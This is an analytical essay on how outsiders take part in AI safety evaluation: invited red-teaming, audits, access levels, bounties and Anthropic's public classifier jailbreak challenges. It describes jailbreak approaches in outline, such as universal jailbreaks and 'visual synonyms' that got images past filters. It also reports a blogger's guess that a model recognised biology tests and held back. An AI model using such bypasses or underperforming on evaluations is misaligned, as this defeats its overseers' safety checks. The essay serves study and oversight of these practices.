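# Outside participation in AI safety evaluation: invited red-teaming and independent auditing

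## What outside participation is and what makes it independent

Outside participation in AI safety evaluation means that people who don't work for an AI developer help find or judge the risks of its models or practices. A developer here is a company that trains and releases AI models, and a frontier developer builds the most capable ones. The outsiders may be academics, testing nonprofits, government institutes, professional auditors, journalists or ordinary users. Developers invite some of them and are legally required to admit others, while some work without asking permission.

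Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, called outside participation "external scrutiny" and saw two uses for it. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, which matters because companies sometimes hide what they know, as tobacco firms did when they concealed data on the harm their products did for about fifty years. Outsiders can also find what the developer missed, since a model can behave in far more ways than any one company's staff could check. But badly designed scrutiny could create a false sense of security. The paper gives the example of Enron, the energy company whose auditors failed to uncover and report its fraud, in part because they were not independent of its management.

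A developer can let outsiders test its model and still control what they find out. It can choose who the testers are, which version of the model they test, how many days they get and which parts of their report become public. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say that frontier developers largely control all of this today, whether they agree to an outside evaluation or commission and pay for one. Outside participation alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the model independently. The terms of participation matter more, as does their effect on other outsiders who might have tested the model on their own terms.

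### The forms it takes

People in the field use the same words for very different activities. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen writes that some people use "red teaming" to mean open-ended probing of a system, while others mean an attack that targets one risk chosen in advance. People use "audit" just as loosely. A law that requires either without defining it may produce an exercise that looks like oversight but misses the lawmakers' purpose. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* said better terminology was needed, along with legal protection for evaluators. The definitions that follow are therefore partly a matter of choice.

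Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A developer's own staff can do this, but in invited red-teaming the developer selects outsiders to do it and sets the terms of their access. A bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders who report flaws of a stated kind. Through a researcher access programme, a developer gives credits, data or special model access to researchers it approves.

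Third-party evaluation is the broadest term and covers any test or review by an outside organisation, whatever its degree of independence. An independent audit is much narrower. It is an outside assessment against stated criteria, in which the auditor controls the method and the conclusions and the developer cannot suppress an unfavourable result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add a condition about access. They define auditing a frontier developer as verifying its safety and security claims, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, on the basis of "deep, secure access to non-public information".

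Community-initiated scrutiny is testing that researchers, journalists, users or affected groups begin without the developer's invitation. It often relies on a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith testing. A newer form of outside participation is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to that of its own staff. They work under an agreement that should cover access, security, evaluator independence and legal protection, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

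Bogen plots all such activities on two axes, how broad the inquiry is and how independent the inquirer is, and points out a trade-off. People with no tie to a company are the freest to raise concerns about it, but they tend to lack the access needed to look closely. The company's own testers tend to have that access but are less free to raise concerns.

### Six questions to ask of any case

Anderljung and colleagues, building on earlier work on algorithmic audits, listed four kinds of decision over which a developer must give up some control before scrutiny counts as independent: how the scrutinisers are chosen and paid, the scope and methods of their work, what access they get, and what happens to the results. With the addition of who proposed the evaluation, the list can be rearranged into six questions: who had the idea, who chose the evaluators and the scope, who paid, what access the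 evaluators had, what was published, and what consequences the results had.

1. Who started the exercise? METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do autonomously, answers this openly. On the page METR's *Evaluation reports*, each evaluation carries a label. Of the eleven dated from September 2024 to November 2025, eight are marked "Partnership" and three, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models from China, "No company involvement". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, describes third-party assessments as something its member firms use "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence or supplement their expertise. That wording leaves the choice of occasion with the firm.

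2. Who chose the evaluators and the scope? A developer that sets the scope can put the important questions out of bounds. Even a free choice of evaluators may not bring much variety, because, as Kalkar and colleagues note, the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff.

3. What access did the evaluators have? Whoever grants access holds something close to a veto over the whole exercise.

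4. Who paid? Payment includes computing credits and free use of a model as well as fees.

5. Who could publish? Between full freedom and full secrecy lies the redaction right, the developer's right to remove stated kinds of information from an evaluator's report. Much depends on whether those kinds are narrow (a recipe for a weapon, say) or broad enough to take in an embarrassing result.

6. What could the findings change? Testing that ends before release can, in principle, delay the release. Testing that starts afterwards can at most lead to new safeguards or a recall. Bogen has seen a number of evaluations identify a problem and the company go ahead regardless, and recommends settling in advance what will follow from each possible conclusion.

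An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. A publicly funded government institute may still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a researcher who is completely free to publish may have access only to the public product. It can also be hard to find out how independent an evaluator is. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that share non-public information with outsiders usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

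### The ladder of access

The lowest level of access is black-box access, where an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as any customer can. Higher levels include access to special versions of the model, its internal workings, the company's internal documents and, near the top, interviews with staff.

A single scale is a simplification, though. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate access to the model, information about it, and time, each of which a developer can grant or refuse independently.

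For model access they distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box. Their black-box category is broader than usual and includes checkpoints (versions of a model saved at various points in its training), the model's raw written reasoning, the option to switch off input and output filters, and a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator still only sends text in and reads text out, but this extra access can answer questions that testing the public product cannot. For example, if a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or only refusing, but testing the helpful-only version will usually show which.

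Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the evaluator's own data. One useful part of that view is the log-probability, which measures how likely the model is to produce each next piece of text. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can compute the chance of that answer without having to sample it.

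White-box access also lets an evaluator inspect the activations inside the network, compute the gradients that show how its outputs depend on its parameters, and fine-tune the model towards any objective. These methods can uncover behaviour that input-output testing misses. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

Information about the model covers its training data, how the developer deploys it, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. The developer can share more or less detail on each. For test results, it might give only an assurance, as when OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. It might instead share its full internal reports with transcripts, which would let an evaluator see whether a low danger score reflects a harmless model or a test run with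 too little effort.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out its signatories' obligations to outside evaluators, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. OpenAI's GPT-4 had gone through six months of evaluation before release, and in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought six months should be the minimum.

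From these parts Charnock and colleagues assemble three levels, each of which includes the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only version, raw reasoning and switchable filters | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, assurances about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
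| AL2 | Grey-box: log-probabilities, fine-tuning, filter responses | Tool and sampling settings, detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning to any objective | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They think AL1 is the minimum the EU code requires, and that frontier developers could provide AL2 now. The objections to higher levels are mostly about security. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a leaked list of weaknesses in its filters would help attackers. The authors reply that controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements, all routine in other industries, can likely contain these risks. Substituting one kind of access for another is harder. Richer data may partly make up for a short deadline,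 but no amount of documentation will reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour activated by a secret trigger) to someone who can only sample outputs.

This taxonomy concerns tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, so it does not cover the company developing the model. Brundage and colleagues also consider access to governance records, information about how computing power is allocated, and staff interviews. Governance records might show whether managers followed their own safety policy when they approved a release, which a model's outputs cannot show, and staff who were present might explain what the records leave out. Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at only the lowest of four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

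At every rung, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to report what they could not assess as well as what passed and failed. "Insufficient evidence" would then be a legitimate result, and a company would gain less by withholding documents.

### Taking part without control

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish participation from control with a framework called PAAI, for Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power has two parts. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks and measures to use, how to score the results and who writes them up. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation depends on, including the ability to withdraw them. Access covers who is eligible, for how long, and whether evaluators run the model themselves or work on outputs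 that someone else gives them. Adequacy is whether the arrangement is rigorous enough and fits the setting it is supposed to inform. Independence is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish, repeat the work and continue it without anyone's approval.

The paper uses the term "extractive collaboration" for evaluators who have authority over neither the design nor the execution of a test, and who only supply data or labour to a test that belongs to others. Evaluators with authority over design alone are in "dependent innovation". Those with authority over both, but who are short of money or people, have "constrained independence". A group can also have authority over execution alone, when it runs tests that others wrote.

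Of twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 assessed this way, only two reached high independence: a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African project on sentiment in tweets. In both, the team held design and infrastructure authority. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, is more typical and was partially independent. African researchers designed it, but they tested the models through the companies' commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI, and the companies could have ended that access. No project with design authority alone was more than partially independent.

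To check whether scarce resources in Africa were enough to explain the gap, the authors also coded the roles of all ten members of an international network of government AI safety institutes in three joint testing exercises the network had published. In the July 2025 exercise, on AI agents, Kenya's institute built ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the results. Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Kenya has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises, and neither does Canada, a rich country. The authors conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give a participant authority over it, and that extra resources on the same terms would not close the gap.

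The evidence is only suggestive. Adan and colleagues define independence partly as being able to run and repeat tests, so part of the link between independence and infrastructure authority is true by definition, as they acknowledge. The results also depend on how they code resources. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but count a cloud company's credits as only partly the evaluator's own. That choice explains much of the difference in how they code Sunbird, which had a grant, and Lelapa AI in South Africa, which controlled its own design and publication but ran on Microsoft credits. Public documents also cannot show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run the models.

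The authors have not yet applied the framework to the well-funded evaluators who work with frontier developers, but the distinction applies to them too. An invited red-teamer who tests a list of topics chosen by the developer, through an account the developer can close, has neither kind of authority. A testing organisation that uses its own methods but relies on the developer for access to the model has one of the two.

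### The AEF-1 standard

PAAI is a way of describing arrangements, while AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025, is a standard for judging a particular evaluation. Its full title includes the phrase "minimum operating conditions" and refers to independent third-party work. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff contributed to the standard, so evaluators helped write the terms they would like to work under.

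As Adan and colleagues summarise the standard, evaluators need technical access (at least open-ended querying, and ideally access to the model's internals), enough computing power to explore and rerun tests, enough time to be thorough, and autonomy over scope, methods and the presentation of results. They should also be transparent about their methods. Charnock and colleagues add that, where relevant, evaluators should see the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), an account of the training process and data, the developer's earlier test results and the weaknesses it already knows about. If ordinary users can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

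AEF-1 requires access to be sufficient for the characteristics under test, but Charnock and colleagues complain that neither it nor the EU code specifies when a given kind of access becomes necessary. A developer and an evaluator could both cite the standard and still disagree about whether the evaluator needs log-probabilities. Even so, the standard is demanding. Of the eight African projects in which an African team carried out an evaluation that AEF-1 could be applied to, none documents every condition, and Adan and colleagues suspect that few academic evaluations anywhere would. They also object that organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting. An evaluation can meet the conditions even if the evaluator has no assurance of access to the next model.

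### Crowding out and crowding in

Crowding out, a term from economics, here means that growth in one form of outside participation causes another form to shrink. Crowding in means that the growth causes another form to grow too. If researchers who would have tested a model uninvited joined the developer's programme instead, that would be crowding out. If a bounty taught people skills that they went on to use without an invitation, that would be crowding in. Both are hard to establish because an alarming incident or a new law could increase several forms at once without any of them having affected the others.

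## Invited experts: OpenAI's external red-teaming

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has asked outsiders to attack its models before release since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. For the language model GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, it recruited more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. OpenAI approached these people itself. It conceded in the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) that they typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards.)

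Later in 2023 OpenAI opened a Red Teaming Network, to which anyone could apply. It had previously assembled a new group before each big launch, and now wanted a standing group of specialists to call on throughout a model's development. It sought chemists, lawyers, anthropologists, linguists and specialists in child safety, and gave priority to geographic spread. Applicants needed no experience with language models but had to be free of conflicts of interest. Members could commit as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI decided whom to call for each project. OpenAI described the network as a complement to third-party audits.

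Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI said soon afterwards that it might reopen them "in the near future", but in November 2026 its web page still showed the 2023 deadline and no second round.

### One campaign, step by step

In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of how OpenAI works with the experts it invites. They call each exercise a campaign, a test of one model, system or risk area with a defined scope.

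OpenAI staff decide which risks a red-teaming campaign will test first, since they have seen the early test results and know where to expect new abilities. They also consider how people are likely to use the model and where earlier models broke content rules. For each area, they write questions about what the risk is, who might suffer from it and who or what would cause it. In cybersecurity, for example, they might ask whether the model makes finding and exploiting a software flaw much faster or cheaper, or lets less skilled people do it. The outside experts can then sharpen these questions or add new ones, which gives them some influence over the design after OpenAI has drafted the scope.

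OpenAI decides whom to recruit based on the risks it wants to test. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI needed people who knew about misinformation and about bias in images. Recruits may be individuals, academic groups or firms that sell red-teaming as a service.

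OpenAI then decides which version of the model they will get. Ahmad and colleagues describe four options.

| Version | What it is good for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do, in time to guide the first safety training | Harder to use, may understate the model's abilities, and differs from the eventual product |
| Before release, some safeguards | Testing refusals and newly trained abilities | Still differs from the eventual product |
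| Before release, safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system | Testing filters as well as refusals | May lack the account enforcement and misuse detection of the live product |
| After release | Testing exactly what users get | Users already have it |

Early findings are the easiest to act on but the quickest to go out of date. A tester may spend a week documenting a failure that the next round of training removes anyway.

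OpenAI then gives red-teamers instructions and an interface. To look for unknown risks, it often lets them explore freely. For a more structured test, it sets the topics, the kind of attacker to imagine and the report format. The interface also affects what they find. A programming interface lets them send prompts in bulk, while the consumer product shows them what ordinary users will see. A specialised feedback platform can show several answers to the same prompt side by side, which makes an occasional bad answer easier to spot.

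Red-teamers record each finding, usually in a set format. They save the prompt and the answer, or the whole conversation, and add the type of risk, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating.

OpenAI's staff then decide which findings count as failures. They check whether an existing policy covers each finding and, if so, whether the model broke that policy. If no policy applies, they either write one or change their view of how the model should behave. Red-teamers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, but the company makes the final decision.

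The last step is to turn findings into tests that OpenAI can run again. The clearest example is DALL-E 3, in which a language model rewrites each user's request before the image generator receives it. Red-teamers had found gaps involving misleading images, self-harm and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) for sexual content. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, then checked whether the language model refused each bad request or rewrote it into a harmless one. OpenAI could easily repeat that test on later versions without the human testers.

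Red-teaming findings sometimes lead directly to a fix. Red-teamers testing DALL-E discovered that "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like something forbidden, could get sexually explicit pictures past the system's defences. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

The campaign for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could hold a spoken conversation, was much larger than the one for GPT-4. It involved more than 100 red-teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), they worked in four phases, from early checkpoints to the finished voice mode in a phone app. They found that the model occasionally replied, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's own voice. This was unsettling and pointed to a risk of fraud and impersonation. OpenAI responded with safeguards and tests that detect when the model's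 speech departs from its preset voices. It also reused the red-teamers' recordings to check how well the model handled different voices and accents.

### The practice in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since narrowed what it means by red-teaming. In 2023 it used the term for a broad range of activities, including open-ended exploration of what a model could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves the term for detailed attacks on particular safeguards and sorts other outside work into three types: evaluations in which an outside laboratory applies its own methods, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and "subject-matter expert probing". Some of what the GPT-4 experts did would now count as expert probing. In a later example of such probing, for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored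 how useful its guidance would be to someone like themselves and to a novice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes jailbreak testing by four private red-teaming organisations. All four had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches and combined human attackers with automated ones. OpenAI considers these long relationships an advantage because the testers learn its policies and improve their attacks over time. The relationships also give each organisation a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

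OpenAI gave the four organisations what it calls grey-box access. A special testing interface showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they could target weak points more systematically than a customer could. Charnock and colleagues define grey-box access more broadly, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning as well as this kind of feedback.

A jailbreak counted as a serious finding only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model competent, since a jailbroken model that can no longer write working code is little use to a hacker. OpenAI measured competence in cybersecurity with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met both criteria.

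OpenAI's own automated attackers did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and the company then put mitigations in place. Much of its internal red-teaming could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which OpenAI doesn't expose through its external interfaces. One measured portion of the internal search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. The internal and external results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI did not say whether its internal findings would have met the criteria it set for the outsiders. Still, the outsiders' failure to find anything is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if they had had the same access. OpenAI's account of their work omits their names, how many people took part and how many hours they spent.

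Other outsiders also tested Astra. OpenAI has separate arrangements with METR and with American and British government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the arrangements with the government institutes.

### Pay, secrecy and permission to publish

OpenAI compensates network members for the time they spend on a project. It offers compensation to every third-party assessor, in cash or free use of its models, although some assessors decline on principle. It says that payment never depends on the result.

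Members of the Red Teaming Network work for OpenAI under non-disclosure agreements, some with no end date, although membership does not restrict their other research. The rules of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which offered in April 2026 to pay vetted biology red-teamers, also put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement.

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test models before release. Under one of them, an assessor may use its work in non-commercial research publications if it first submits them to OpenAI and gets written approval. The same excerpt treats the outputs of any unreleased model, and anything the assessor discovers by using it, as confidential. "Unreleased" includes individual snapshots of a model. If an assessor finds an alarming behaviour in an early snapshot, and OpenAI trains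 it away before launch without ever releasing that snapshot, the assessor still needs permission to describe what it saw.

A second excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too. A third, less restrictive excerpt seems to come from a different kind of contract. It lifts confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, and immediately for non-commercial publications about the version OpenAI has released to the public. Because OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, readers can't tell which terms applied to which assessor, or how closely an individual red-teamer's contract resembles them.

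OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it wants to enable publication. Several outside reports have come out after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5 and one on OpenAI's o1 model by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. But the power to approve a whole text is broader than a right to redact, which covers only stated kinds of information. An evaluator and a developer can also disagree in good faith about what is factually accurate. If OpenAI had ever refused permission, the public would probably not know, since the assessor would be under the same agreement.

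### What the method can show

Invited red-teaming is good at finding failures that nobody thought to look for. Before GPT-4o, for example, developers had little reason to test whether a chatbot would mimic its user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers particularly valuable when a model has a new ability and nobody yet knows what a good benchmark for it would measure. The testing often happens before release, so the developer can still fix what the testers find.

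External red-teaming also brings in knowledge that a company may lack, such as familiarity with a region's politics or with how a laboratory procedure tends to go wrong. Outside experts don't always agree with the company's tests, or with one another. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi compared the biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026. OpenAI's own tests suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found gains in some areas and losses in others, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. The blogger guesses that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Without the outside results, readers would have had less reason to doubt OpenAI's scores.

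Red-teaming can't show how common a failure is, because red-teamers choose the prompts they think most likely to break the model. A random sample of prompts from ordinary use could provide an estimate. If 3,000 such prompts produced no failures, the true failure rate would probably be below one in 1,000, because at that rate a sample with no failures would occur only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

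A fixed set of test questions does give a rate, though only for that set. On SecureBio's test of biological safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason OpenAI puts so much effort into turning red-team findings into repeatable tests.

The results also go out of date quickly. In September 2026 the four private organisations reported no qualifying jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. In November OpenAI disclosed that jailbreak resistance had regressed in GPT-6.2 Astra and that it had adjusted what the model refuses. Ahmad and colleagues list outdated results among the limits of their method, along with high cost, possible psychological harm to testers who work with violent or abusive material, and the unfair advantage that early access gives testers with their own research or business interests.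 They expect the work to get harder as models improve, because fewer people will know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

A red-teaming campaign also cannot establish that a release decision was sound, because the company decides what to do with the red-teamers' findings. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage of development. Its Safety Advisory Group may review those decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI held back one model in 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. So evidence can stop a release, but OpenAI wrote the standards and judged whether the model met them. Ahmad and colleagues seem to recognize this gap, since they write that red-teaming should be combined with "externally specified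 thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

### The charge of security theatre

The best-known criticism of AI red-teaming is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), by Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and colleagues. They reviewed industry red-teaming exercises and the research literature, and found little agreement about what red-teaming was. Exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing, what resources they had and what happened afterwards, and their purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

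This criticism is narrower than the title suggests, because Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. OpenAI doesn't claim that red-teaming is enough. Ahmad and colleagues cite the criticism where they say that red-teaming is no panacea, and they thank Feffer for comments on their paper. The remaining dispute is over whether people outside the company can tell a thorough campaign from a superficial one.

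In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Evan Shieh and Thema Monroe-White studied ten corporate self-audits of language models and argued that these overlooked sociotechnical harms, which arise from how a system interacts with the society around it. Inviting outsiders differs from a self-audit, but the company chooses the questions in both cases. OpenAI's list of possible areas for red-teaming is broad and includes bias, medicine, law and elections. Its 2026 engagements with the four private organisations and SecureBio focused much more narrowly on jailbreaks and on biological and cyber risks. There are good reasons to prioritise catastrophic risks, but a red-teamer who disagrees with the company's priorities can do little to change them from inside a campaign.

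The complaint that nobody can verify the work is harder to answer. OpenAI chooses which examples to publish of red-team findings that influenced its decisions. Readers can learn from the voice imitation case that one finding led to a fix, but not how many serious findings didn't. OpenAI argues that full disclosure would be dangerous, because a jailbreak that few people know about is useful to attackers, and that it can share sensitive material with testers only because of confidentiality agreements.

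Both points are reasonable, but they don't justify keeping everything secret. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining the model. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. It could do much the same for red-teaming, without revealing any jailbreaks, by publishing the number of findings at each level of severity and how many it had fixed before release.

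## Bounties and public contests

OpenAI picks the experts for its red-teaming campaigns and pays them for their time. A bounty pays for results instead, and is usually open to more people. A public contest is similar, but it has a closing date and judges who rank the entries.

The idea of offering bounties comes from software. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its web browser in 1995, and many technology companies now do the same. Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied the Chrome and Firefox bounties in 2013 and found that each had cost less than $600,000 over three years and accounted for roughly a quarter of the security flaws the browser's developers fixed. In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposed that AI developers try "bias and safety bounties". It argued that people outside a company had too little reason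 to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. Twitter tried the idea in 2021 with a contest to find bias in the algorithm that cropped users' pictures.

Bias is harder to define than a security flaw. Josh Kenway, Camille François and colleagues addressed this problem in *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), a report for the Algorithmic Justice League. They wanted bounties to involve the people an algorithm affects, who may recognise harms that a security specialist would miss. Anthropic and OpenAI have focused more narrowly, and their highest-paying safety bounties are for ways to bypass safeguards on dangerous knowledge.

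### The terms of a bounty

A bounty's terms specify which kinds of flaws count, who may look for them, how serious a flaw must be to qualify, what the developer pays, and what the finder may tell the public.

The scope is the hardest part of a bounty to write. An email program that lets a stranger read your email clearly has a flaw, but it is less clear whether a chatbot has one when it gives a single dangerous answer to an odd phrasing. Developers have mostly handled this by paying for universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines as techniques that work across a wide range of prompts. In practice, the developer writes a list of harmful questions and pays people who can get the model to answer them. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt made GPT-5.5 answer five biology questions in a fresh chat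 without setting off its moderation.

OpenAI (2026) turned that offer into an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the reward. In March, it had launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for problems with AI agents that act on a user's behalf (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that hijacks someone's agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

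| Programme and date of terms | Who can take part | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety (March 2026) | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology (July 2026) | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
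| OpenAI, safety (March 2026) | The public | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 |

Both private programmes give the developer a lot of discretion over payment. Anthropic grades answers with an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale. OpenAI may make smaller awards for partial successes but doesn't promise to.

### Anthropic's tests of its safeguards

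Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for its released models when it added another in the summer of 2024. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard the company had not yet released. Anthropic partnered with HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies. The safeguard consisted of classifiers, AI models that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, and block material that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

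*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the results, reports that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 participated actively, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Everyone worked on the same ten questions. A language model graded each answer against one from an unguarded model, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well. Participants then learned which of their answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could try once more.

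Participants sent in 113 reports, and none had passing answers to all ten questions. Nine reports had passing answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour on average, though the true number of hours could plausibly be between 3,200 and 7,400.

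The system that withstood these attacks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading method, and some of their "passing" answers would have been little use to a weapon-maker. One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but Anthropic traced this to a mistake in how it had deployed the classifiers and didn't count it as a classifier failure. That is reasonable in a research paper, but either kind of failure would help an attacker.

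Anthropic then opened testing to the public. For a week in February 2025 it put a guarded version of Claude online with eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. It offered no money until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. According to the blog post accompanying Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal, another borderline and the other two not universal. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total, more than it had promised.

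The open test had different questions from the private round, and its automatic grader gave people much faster feedback, so the results don't show that the crowd found what the invited testers had missed. The two results are also statistically compatible. If universal jailbreaks turned up at an average rate of one per 1,600 hours, testers would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours (e^(−4,720/1,600) ≈ 0.05). The private round had shown that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it hadn't ruled them out.

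The software developer Simon Willison objected to the target itself, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. *Constitutional Classifiers* offers the best reply, a simple model that treats making a weapon as a sequence of steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, which is roughly what the most successful participant managed, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The paper calls the model illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. The model is also of little use for assessing the risk from an attacker who already knows most of the steps and needs help with one, which is the risk Willison's objection should make us worry about.

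Anthropic has kept raising the reward, and in May 2025 it offered $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). It then moved the participants on to Claude Opus 4. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) tested a later design with human red-teamers and operational support from HackerOne. They report that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. This version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The bounties don't account for all of that improvement, but they gave Anthropic a demanding test to repeat as it made the classifiers less disruptive to ordinary users.

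### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

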